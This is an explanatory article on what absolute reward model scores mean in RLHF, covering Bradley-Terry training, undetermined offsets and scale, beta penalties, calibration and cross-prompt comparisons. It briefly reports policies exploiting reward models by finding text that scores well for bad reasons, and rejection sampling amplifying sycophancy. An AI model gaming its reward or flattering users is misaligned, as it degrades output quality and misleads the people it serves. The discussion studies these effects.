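# What absolute reward model scores do and do not mean

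## Reward models and the numbers they produce

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number. Developers of AI assistants use the number as a stand-in for human judgment, and a higher number is supposed to mean that people would like the response better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model by rewarding it for responses that score well. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes scalar reward models, the kind that return a single number, as the standard choice in RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, the last of which relied on scores from a public reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

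Most reward models learn only from records of which of two answers people preferred, so a single score from one of them is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Tokens and probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can handle. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) covers every token in both vocabularies. The tokens it lists include ordinary words, fragments of computer code, emoji and several kinds of blank space.

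A language model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are very small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −4.6 in this example, using natural logarithms).

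Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. RLHF researchers call the language model in training a "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions with certain probabilities.

### Replacing the output layer

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. A final output layer converts the hidden state into one number per vocabulary entry, and these numbers determine the next-token probabilities. To build a scalar reward model, developers replace this output layer with a much smaller one that has a single output. The new layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

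*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward model built this way for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The team started from a version of GPT-3 that had already learned from human-written example responses. According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, the new layer usually takes only the hidden state at the last token, when the network has processed the prompt and the entire response, and produces one number for the whole text.

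The score can be any real number, positive or negative, and nothing in this design puts it on a familiar scale. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, started the new layer with random weights, as did the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Scores from such a model are noise before training, so any meaning they have afterwards comes from the training.

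The rest of the network comes from the language model and keeps some of its biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma and traced differences in what they reward to the original language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models built on Llama and Gemma, controlling for the source and quantity of preference data.

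### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons are often easier to make than ratings and more reliable. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the data contain many contradictions, and a sensible model of them has to use probabilities.

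Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Give response *a* the score r_a and response *b* the score r_b. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5.

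Suppose a reward model scores one response 2.0 and another response to the same prompt 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first response is 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 0.82, which is odds of about 4.5 to 1. A gap of 3 would give a probability of 0.95, and a gap of 5 would give 0.99.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

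loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

If the labeler chose the response scored 2.0, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the labeler chose the other one, the loss is −log 0.18, about 1.70. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. In the first case, the adjustment pushes the two scores slightly further apart. In the second, it pushes them closer together, about four and a half times as strongly. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have produced the same prediction and loss.

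The Bradley-Terry model is better suited to sport, where the same players meet repeatedly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modeling with chatbot arenas, websites where people vote on the answers of competing chatbots. One arena had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 contests each, which is ample for estimating every chatbot's rating. In a typical preference dataset, each response takes part in exactly one comparison. The network therefore has to predict a response's score from its text, using what it learned from comparisons among other responses, rather than summarize the response's own wins and losses. It will produce a score just as readily for a response unlike anything in the data.

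Sun and colleagues also list the assumptions under which the formula describes human labelers. Each response must have a fixed true value given its prompt. Each labeler judges that value with some personal bias, and the difference between a labeler's biases on the two responses must follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution would give a different model with a slightly different formula. These assumptions are convenient, but few people would defend them as psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a messier process and explicitly denies that it implies human values are a single number.

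### What people do with scores

The best-known use is training a policy. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process tends to find text that scores well for bad reasons, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model from which the training started. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* the full reward for a response y to a prompt x was

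R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy being trained, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy. The factor β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If a response scores 2.0, β is 0.1, and training has made the response 20 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.3, and the remaining reward is about 1.7.

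The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The summarization team tested the penalty's effect by training policies with different penalty strengths and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Mild optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, the labelers' judgments fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher predictions went with worse summaries.

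The method still helps when used with care. In the Amazon project, the reward-model stage raised the model's win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2 from 83% to 89% on difficult prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative-writing prompts. Chang and colleagues nonetheless warn that a higher-scoring response is not always better.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, mentions several uses for them besides reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to one prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers can also train the language model further on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied rejection sampling to models with deliberately implanted faults and found that it weakened some of the faults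 but amplified sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied human preferences, reward models were also considerably worse at picking the best of several responses than at ordering pairs. The reward model that Amazon used ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, one of the best results.

Developers can also use scores to filter data. They score every example in a large collection and discard the low-scoring ones. In the simplest version, they apply one cut-off to responses to thousands of different prompts.

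Finally, some researchers study reward models themselves because they consider them the most direct record of the values developers are trying to instil. Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A small reward model built on Gemma 2 gave "LOVE" 4.56, near the top of its ranking, and "pathologist" −9.25, near the bottom among slurs and words for violent crime.

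### Scores from other sources

Rewards can come from methods other than training on preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model can learn by regression to predict the ratings people gave to single responses. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) tried this and got about the same accuracy as with comparisons. An ordinary language model can act as a judge and write out a grade, although *RRC* (2026) found such judges better suited to ranking responses than to supplying scores for training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a reward can be computed without a separate reward model, as beta times the logarithm of the ratio between a trained policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's.

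### Token heatmaps

A score covers a whole response, but people want to know which words were responsible for it. A token heatmap seems to show this. It displays the response with each token shaded or coloured according to a number, so that a few words stand out. Some heatmaps use lighter and darker shades of one colour. Others use two colours, often red for low numbers and green or blue for high ones.

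*From r to Q* (2024) contains a typical example. It shows two summaries of a Reddit post by somebody wondering whether to negotiate a job offer. In the accurate summary, the offer is 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers altered the second to mention 250k and a management position. They then shaded every token in both summaries by a log-probability ratio of the kind just described, with darker shades for higher values. They read the result as showing that the model had singled out the false details. Other heatmaps use numbers from a scalar reward model, for instance by scoring the response after each successive token.

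Both kinds of output appear in papers, blog posts and screenshots, often with little indication of how to read them. A score of −9 is close to the lowest that the small Gemma-based model gave any one-word answer to the "greatest thing" question. In the same experiment, −9 is slightly above the average token score for one of the Skywork reward models, and the average for another model from the same developer is −30.4. When Chang and colleagues scored a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, even the responses that people had preferred averaged −4.23. What, then, does a reader learn from seeing a response scored −9, or a word coloured dark red?

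## What preference training fixes and what it leaves free

A reader learns almost nothing from a lone score of −9, because the training loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Preference pairs determine those gaps, in a unit that depends on how noisy the labels are, but not where zero lies.

### Adding a constant to every score for one prompt

Take a reward model r and add a number c(x) to each of its scores. This number, the offset, may differ from prompt to prompt, but it has to be the same for every response to a given prompt. Call the new reward model r′:

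r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For two responses a and b to the prompt x, the new gap is

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = [r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

The offset cancels. The Bradley-Terry probability is a function of the gap alone, so

P′(a preferred to b) = σ(r′(x, a) − r′(x, b)) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) = P(a preferred to b).

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of one of these probabilities, so it also stays the same, as does the average loss over a dataset. The gap keeps its sign too, so a scores above b under r′ exactly when it does under r. Every ranking of responses to one prompt is therefore unchanged, and so are the winner in best-of-N sampling and pair accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the labelers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) give this derivation in *Poolwise*, a study of how well scores work for selecting training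 data.

Suppose three responses score 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Adding an offset of −30 changes the scores to −28.0, −29.5 and −31.0, but the predicted probability that people prefer the first to the second is still 0.82. Another offset could add 50 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 50 from the score of every answer about law, and the loss on the preference data would not change. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help anyone choose among these reward models, because they all fit any such dataset equally well. Statisticians call the offset "not identified". Sun and colleagues' theoretical results for neural reward models therefore concern the true reward up to an additive constant.

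Overlooking the constant can distort estimates of a reward model's uncertainty. One way to estimate it is to train several copies of the model and measure how widely their scores for the same response spread. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, warns that the copies may differ by constants that the loss ignores, which makes the spread too large. Suppose one copy scores a pair of responses 2.0 and 0.5, and another scores them 8.0 and 6.5. The two copies make identical predictions about the pair, because the gap is 1.5 in both cases, but their scores for the first response have a standard deviation of 4.2. A developer who took that as uncertainty would conclude that the copies disagree badly. The ETH team avoids this by adding a penalty during training that pulls the scores towards zero.

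### Why every prompt has its own constant

Ratings in a chess league also have a free constant, but only one for the whole league. If a chain of games connects every pair of players, the games determine all the differences in rating, because the differences along a chain add up. Setting one player's rating then fixes all the others. The same holds for chatbot arenas. Sun and colleagues note that enough votes determine the chatbots' scores up to one constant.

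If the players in two leagues never meet, each league's ratings have their own free constant, so nobody can tell from the results whether a player rated 1,600 in one league would beat a player rated 1,500 in the other.

In preference data, labelers compare responses to the same prompt, such as two recipes for lentil soup, but never responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and an explanation of a tenancy agreement. A dataset of 50,000 prompts with two responses each has 100,000 scores to determine. Its labels bear on only the 50,000 gaps within pairs, which leaves 50,000 constants undetermined, one per prompt. Ranking more responses per prompt reduces the undetermined proportion but still leaves one constant for each prompt. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings of nine responses each yielded 36 pairs, but the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are enough to work out all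 36, so one constant is still undetermined. Sparse comparisons can leave more than one constant undetermined for a single prompt. If labelers compare A with B and C with D, and make no other comparisons, no label bears on the gap between A and C.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe each prompt as having its own Bradley-Terry model, and the neural network as merging these models by using one set of weights for all prompts. The network therefore gives every prompt a definite offset, which results from the pretrained weights, the random initialization of the output layer, and side effects of learning the score gaps between responses. Because the prompts share weights, the offsets need not be arbitrary and can even carry useful information about the prompt, but the preference data contains no labels to check them against.

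Other kinds of data would constrain the offset that same-prompt comparisons leave free. Comparisons across prompts would link the scores of responses to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues see no mathematical reason to exclude them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that ratings of single responses also constrain the offset. If a labeler rates a response 3 and the model scores it 2.5, the squared-error loss is 0.25. Adding 10 to the score raises the loss to 90.25, so training on ratings pulls the scores towards the labelers' scale, including its zero point.

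### Multiplying all the scores

Multiplying every score by the same positive number, such as two, does not change which of any two scores is higher, so rankings, pair accuracy and best-of-N choices stay the same.

Doubling a gap from 1.5 to 3 does change the loss, however, because it raises the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response from 0.82 to 0.95. If the labeler chose that response, the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.05. If the labeler chose the other one, it rises from 1.70 to 3.05. Whether doubling lowers the average loss therefore depends on how often labelers choose the higher-scoring response. If they choose it in 82% of many similar pairs, all with a gap of 1.5, the average loss is about 0.47. Doubling the gaps raises it to 0.59, and halving them raises it to 0.52. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency in the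 data.

Preference labels thus carry information about scale, although they carry none about the offset. What they reveal is the size of a difference in quality relative to the noise in people's judgments. If the logistic distribution of labelers' errors, on which the Bradley-Terry formula rests, has width s, the probability of preferring a is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(gap / s),

a result worked out in an appendix to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). Only the ratio of the gap to s enters. A true gap of 1.5 with noise of width 1 produces the same labels as a true gap of 15 with noise of width 10. The standard formula sets s to 1, and any other width disappears into the scores, as Sun and colleagues point out. One point of score is therefore one unit of labeler noise.

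So the same difference in quality can produce different gaps. Suppose careful labelers pick the better of two summaries 95% of the time and hurried labelers pick it 82% of the time. A reward model that fits the careful labelers' choices will score the summaries 3 points apart, and one that fits the hurried labelers' choices will score them 1.5 points apart. As a rough guide to scale, the InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard, that rate would mean each contractor chose the more popular response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.65 points.

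*Labels have Human Values* (2026) proposes a reward model that makes the noise width explicit by grouping annotations by the values behind them and learning a separate divisor, called a temperature, for each group. With a temperature of 2, a gap of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.82. The probability also depends on the shape of the noise. If the errors followed the standard Gaussian distribution that Sun and colleagues consider as an alternative, a gap of 1.5 would give a probability of 0.93.

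### Scores that keep growing

The labels limit the scale of the scores only if they contain noise that the network cannot fit. A set of pairs is perfectly separable if some setting of the network's weights gives every preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. With those weights, multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 widens every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. The loss is 0.0025 at a gap of 6 but never reaches zero, so no finite set of scores is the best one. Similarly, if a chess player has won every game, a higher rating would always fit the results better.

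Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so the preference looks unanimous even if 18% of people would have chosen the other response. A large enough network can learn to score the recorded winner higher in nearly all of its training pairs, including the mislabeled ones. After that, minimizing the loss keeps pushing the scores further apart.

The training signal from a pair weakens as the gap between its two scores grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the signal is proportional to 1 − σ(gap). This factor is 0.5 for a tie, about 0.05 for a gap of 3 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. In the simplest case, where each training step widens the gap in proportion to this factor, each further point eventually takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, but the gap can still grow without limit. The final scale of a reward model's scores therefore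 depends partly on the learning rate, any penalty for large weights, and when the developers stopped training.

Hong and colleagues studied a related process inside the network, where a longer hidden-state vector allows a more extreme score. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of these vectors vary too much, and they identify this as the main reason reward models overfit, becoming more accurate on familiar data but less accurate on new prompts or on responses from new language models. To counter this, they add a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch summing to about zero, which restrains extreme scores. With this penalty, accuracy on the harder tasks of the RM-Bench benchmark rose by more than 5%.

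### How scale trades off against beta

Developers who train a policy on the scores have a second dial that does the same job as scale. For a single prompt, the training tries to maximize the average of R(x, y), the score minus the beta penalty, over the policy's own responses. At the best possible policy this quantity must be equal for all responses. If it were higher for a than for b, moving a little probability from b to a would raise the average. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for the policy gives

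π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to" and the missing factor makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses, that factor drops out:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] · exp([r(x, a) − r(x, b)] / β).

The offset cancels here too, so it has no effect on the ideal policy. Scale and beta affect that policy only through their ratio. With a score gap of 1.5 and a beta of 0.5, the exponential is e³, or about 20, so training multiplies the reference policy's odds of a over b by about 20. Doubling the scores raises the factor to e⁶, about 400, and doubling beta as well returns it to about 20.

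A published beta is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reward model's scale. A beta of 0.1 is a strong restraint when typical gaps are 0.2 points and a weak one when they are 5 points. Conventions for beta also differ. *A-IPO* (2025), which proposes a method for training on preferences, gives the preference probability as σ(gap / β), so beta acts as the noise width. With a beta of 0.5, a gap of 1.5 then means a preference probability of 0.95, instead of the 0.82 given by σ(gap).

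### When a gap can be read as a probability

The logistic function converts the gap between two responses' scores into a predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A reward model is calibrated if these predictions match people's choices, which can only be checked against data. When a calibrated model predicts a preference of 0.8, for example, people choose the favoured response in 80% of such pairs. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't affect calibration, but rescaling them does. Doubling the scores of a perfectly calibrated model raises its predictions of 0.82 to 0.95, although people still choose the favoured response in 82% of those pairs.

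The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, for example all those between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the actual frequency. They then average the differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Suppose a model predicts 0.95 for half of its pairs and is right on 82% of them, and predicts 0.6 for the other half and is right on 60%. The differences are 0.13 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.065.

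A bad reward model can have a low calibration error. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 0.5 for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the order within each pair is random. Errors can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of days. It rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated overall. A reward model could similarly have a low error while being overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about poetry.

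Calibration also depends on whose preferences are being predicted and which responses are being compared. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for human labelers, defines calibration for one target population and one distribution of comparisons. It warns that calibration may fail when the comparisons come from a different distribution. Reinforcement learning causes this shift because the policy gradually starts to write responses unlike those in the preference data.

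Three recent tests gave mixed results. *RewardUQ* trained reward models on about 62,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, an established benchmark. In the calibration diagrams for the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter models, the expected error was below 0.1, so predictions were off by less than ten percentage points on average. That is a decent result, but *RewardUQ* chose its training settings partly for good calibration, allowing an error of at most 0.05 at the selection stage. Most of the smaller models' predictions were also close to 0.5, and the confident ones were slightly too confident.

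Thies and colleagues examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with one correct and three incorrect responses. They converted the four scores into probabilities that each response was the best, then checked these against the correct answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for noticing off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence follows correctness less closely in mathematics because a tiny slip can make an answer completely wrong.

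The standard method for converting the four scores to probabilities takes the exponential of each and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which makes offsets cancel. The formula printed in that study's appendix instead divides each raw score by the sum of the raw scores. With scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, it gives the first response a probability of 0.50. If all four scores were 10 points higher, it would give 0.27, and with negative scores it can produce values that are not probabilities. If the experiment followed the printed formula, its error figures reflect the models' offsets as well as their calibration.

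Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, took a different approach. Their reward model learned from users' reactions to chatbot answers, which the team sorted into four levels of satisfaction, and its scores run from 1 to 4. Nothing in this training makes a gap into log-odds, so the team fitted a conversion on half of the test pairs,

confidence = σ(A × gap + B),

and measured calibration on the other half. The expected error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. When the team kept only the pairs with gaps above 0.2, about half of them remained, and accuracy on those was 87%. Over all pairs it had been 77% or 78%, depending on the size of the model. Without the fitted conversion, a gap of 0.2 would stand for a preference of just 0.55.

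The WILDREWARD result shows that score gaps can be good evidence of confidence even when their unit has no meaning in itself, if someone has fitted the conversion on labelled pairs of the relevant kind. It provides little evidence about whether raw gaps from a model trained on preference pairs are calibrated, so developers who want to use such gaps as probabilities have to check them on fresh labels. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise recommends judging reward models by their calibration, accuracy on new pairs and effects in use, and advises against interpreting a raw score as an absolute utility.

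### Ten reward models on one prompt

The experiment by Christian and colleagues shows how much offsets and scales vary in practice. All ten reward models scored the same one-word answers to the same question about the greatest thing ever, so neither the prompt nor the responses can explain the differences in their scores. The table below gives the mean and variance of each model's scores over the tokens that all the models share. The last column gives the probability that a gap of one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) would imply under the Bradley-Terry model.

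| Reward model | Parameters | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Gap of one standard deviation, read as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | −30.4 | 12.0 | 3.46 | 0.97 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | −18.7 | 5.72 | 2.39 | 0.92 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 8 billion | −14.2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 27 billion | −9.3 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
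| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 3 billion | −6.8 | 2.60 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 2 billion | −5.3 | 1.96 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 8 billion | −0.14 | 0.034 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 8 billion | 0.03 | under 0.001 | under 0.03 | under 0.51 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 8 billion | 16.6 | 9.56 | 3.09 | 0.96 |

A score of −9 lies 2.7 standard deviations below the mean for GRM-Gemma2-2B and would lie more than six above it for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

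Not all of this variation comes from the freedom that preference pairs leave. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list ArmoRM and URM as trained on ratings of single responses. The two QRM models come from a family trained by quantile regression, which predicts a range of values. Thies and colleagues left that family out of their calibration test because its outputs do not fit the Bradley-Terry reading. For these four models, the last column serves only as a warning against taking such numbers literally. A literal reading would imply that ArmoRM has almost no preference between a typical answer and a clearly better one, but its scores just have a very small unit.

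The Skywork models make a fairer comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list both v0.2 models as trained on preference pairs, and the models' mean scores are 9.4 points apart. The two versions built on Gemma 2 are even more alike, with the same developer, underlying language model and number of parameters. They ranked third and fifth on the RewardBench leaderboard when Christian and colleagues selected them, yet their means differ by 21 points and their standard deviations by a factor of 3.4. Judging by these one-word answers, a developer who replaced the newer version with the older one and kept beta the same would weaken the penalty relative to the reward by roughly that factor.

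The means reflect scale as well as offset, because most tokens are bad answers to the question and a model with a larger scale will score bad answers further below good ones. But scale alone cannot explain a mean of −30.4, since even an answer five standard deviations above that mean would score about −13.

### Which statements survive a change of offset or scale

A more drastic change than adding or multiplying is to apply an increasing transformation, meaning any rule that always gives a higher score a higher result. Sun and colleagues argue that learning the true reward up to such a transformation is enough to pick out the best response. But the transformation can change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 3, so that the second gap is twice the first. Passing each score through the logistic function gives 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95. The order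 is the same, but the two gaps are now almost equal.

Ratios of gaps between scores are still useful when only the offset and the scale are in doubt. RewardBench 2 includes prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name any planet. According to Malik and colleagues, part of the benchmark score for these prompts depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the correct answers score 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4 and the best incorrect one scores 1.0, the gap is 1.4 and the spread is 0.6. Adding 50 to all four scores or multiplying them by 10 leaves the gap larger than the spread.

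In the table, "yes" means that a true statement of this type always stays true after the change. The offset can differ by prompt, while the scale factor and the increasing transformation are the same for all prompts.

| Type of statement | Example | New offsets | New scale | Any increasing transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a score | "This response scored below zero" | no | yes | no |
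| Single value | "This response scored −9" | no | no | no |
| Ratio of two scores | "A scored twice as high as B" | no | yes | no |
| Gap, same prompt | "A scored 1.5 points more than B" | yes | no | no |
| Ratio of gaps | "A leads B by twice as much as B leads C" | yes | yes | no |
| Ranking, same prompt | "A scored higher than B" | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranking, different prompts | "The recipe scored higher than the legal advice" | no | yes | yes |

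## Comparing scores across prompts

Suppose a reward model gives a lentil soup recipe a score of 3 and an explanation of a tenancy agreement a score of 1. Preference pairs are not enough to establish that the recipe is the better response, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt would fit the pairs equally well. Yet anyone who filters a dataset with a single cut-off relies on such comparisons.

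A free offset may still carry information. A school inspector who checks only whether each teacher ranks the pupils in a class correctly would never notice if a teacher added 20 marks to everyone's result. But teachers have similar training and habits, so a class that averages 70 may well be stronger than one that averages 50. Finding out would require giving both classes the same exam.

Because a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, its scores may be roughly comparable across prompts. Researchers can measure a prompt's mean score over several responses, but that mean combines the real quality of the responses with an offset specific to that prompt, and the scores alone cannot separate the two. Ratings that apply the same standard to every prompt can provide a common reference for separating them.

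### Predicting a prompt's mean score

If offsets were pure noise, the text of a prompt would not help predict them. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested how predictable mean scores are. Five language models from the Llama and Gemma families each wrote 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored the responses, and the team averaged each set of 32 scores. They then used an off-the-shelf embedding model to turn each prompt into 1,024 numbers. They fitted a linear formula to predict the average score from those numbers, using half of the prompts for fitting and half for testing.

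The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in mean scores that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the overall average, and a negative value is worse than that. Across language models, R² ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 for OpenAssistant's reward model, from 0.29 to 0.45 for GRM-2B, and from 0.22 to 0.44 for InternLM's. Some of this predictive accuracy comes from differences between the four categories. Within single categories, R² was still 0.19 to 0.50 for OpenAssistant's model, but for the other two it stayed below 0.2 in mathematics and instruction following, and a few of their values were negative.

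Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with few responses each, so a network may generalize more easily if it uses one scale for all of them. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts something in common.

Mean scores are therefore not random, but they can still be wrong. If a reward model deducted a point for every hundred words in the prompt, its mean scores would be very predictable, but its scores would be useless for comparing a short question with a long one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a similar formula for six reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings. The formula explained 7% to 31% of the variation in mean scores, and the prompt's length and number of turns explained 1% to 24%.

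Hasanaliyev and colleagues propose a router that chooses which language model should answer a prompt. It predicts each model's mean score on the prompt and subtracts a penalty for computing cost. This does not require comparing scores across prompts, because all the candidates would answer the same prompt and its offset cancels. The router gave better trade-offs between score and cost than always using the same model, but that result does not show whether a score for the recipe can be compared with one for the tenancy agreement.

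### Selecting responses from a mixed pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to test reward model scores across prompts against human ratings. A reward model scores every response in a pool that covers many prompts. The protocol keeps the top-scoring 30%, regardless of prompt, and reports their mean human rating. It separately reports how well the model ranks responses to the same prompt.

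The main pool came from HelpSteer, which predates HelpSteer2. It had 378 prompts with four responses each, and one person had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30% left 454 responses. The six core reward models each had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on preference pairs and three on ratings of single responses.

The responses the models selected had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73, so the models achieved between 41% and 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

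Good ordering within prompts could account for some of that, so the researchers removed the information in each prompt's mean score. Two small language models wrote twelve reference responses to each prompt, and the researchers subtracted the mean score of these responses from the scores of the four candidates. This centring leaves the order of the candidates for each prompt unchanged, so it can affect the selection only through comparisons across prompts.

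| Reward model | Trained on | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating of responses removed | Mean rating of responses added | Change in mean helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | pairs | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.264 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.148 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.150 |
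| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.128 |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1 | ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.066 |

Centring made the selection worse for all six models. The last column is the share replaced times the difference between the two mean ratings, for example 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33 in the first row. The losses were larger than sampling error could explain, and they appeared at every share of the pool the researchers tried keeping, from 10% to 70%.

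The two largest drops were in models trained on pairs, although their training did not constrain the offset. The newer Skywork model fell from 3.27 to 2.94, only 0.11 above random selection, so about three quarters of its advantage had come from differences between prompts.

Any reference mean includes real quality as well as the offset, which helps to explain the loss. Even small models answer easy prompts well, so a good candidate on an easy prompt looks average after centring, while a mediocre candidate on a hard prompt can look excellent because the references are worse. Depending on the reward model, centring removed 29 to 102 places in the selection from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates and added 28 to 91 to the third with the worst-rated. The size of the loss also depended on which language models wrote the references.

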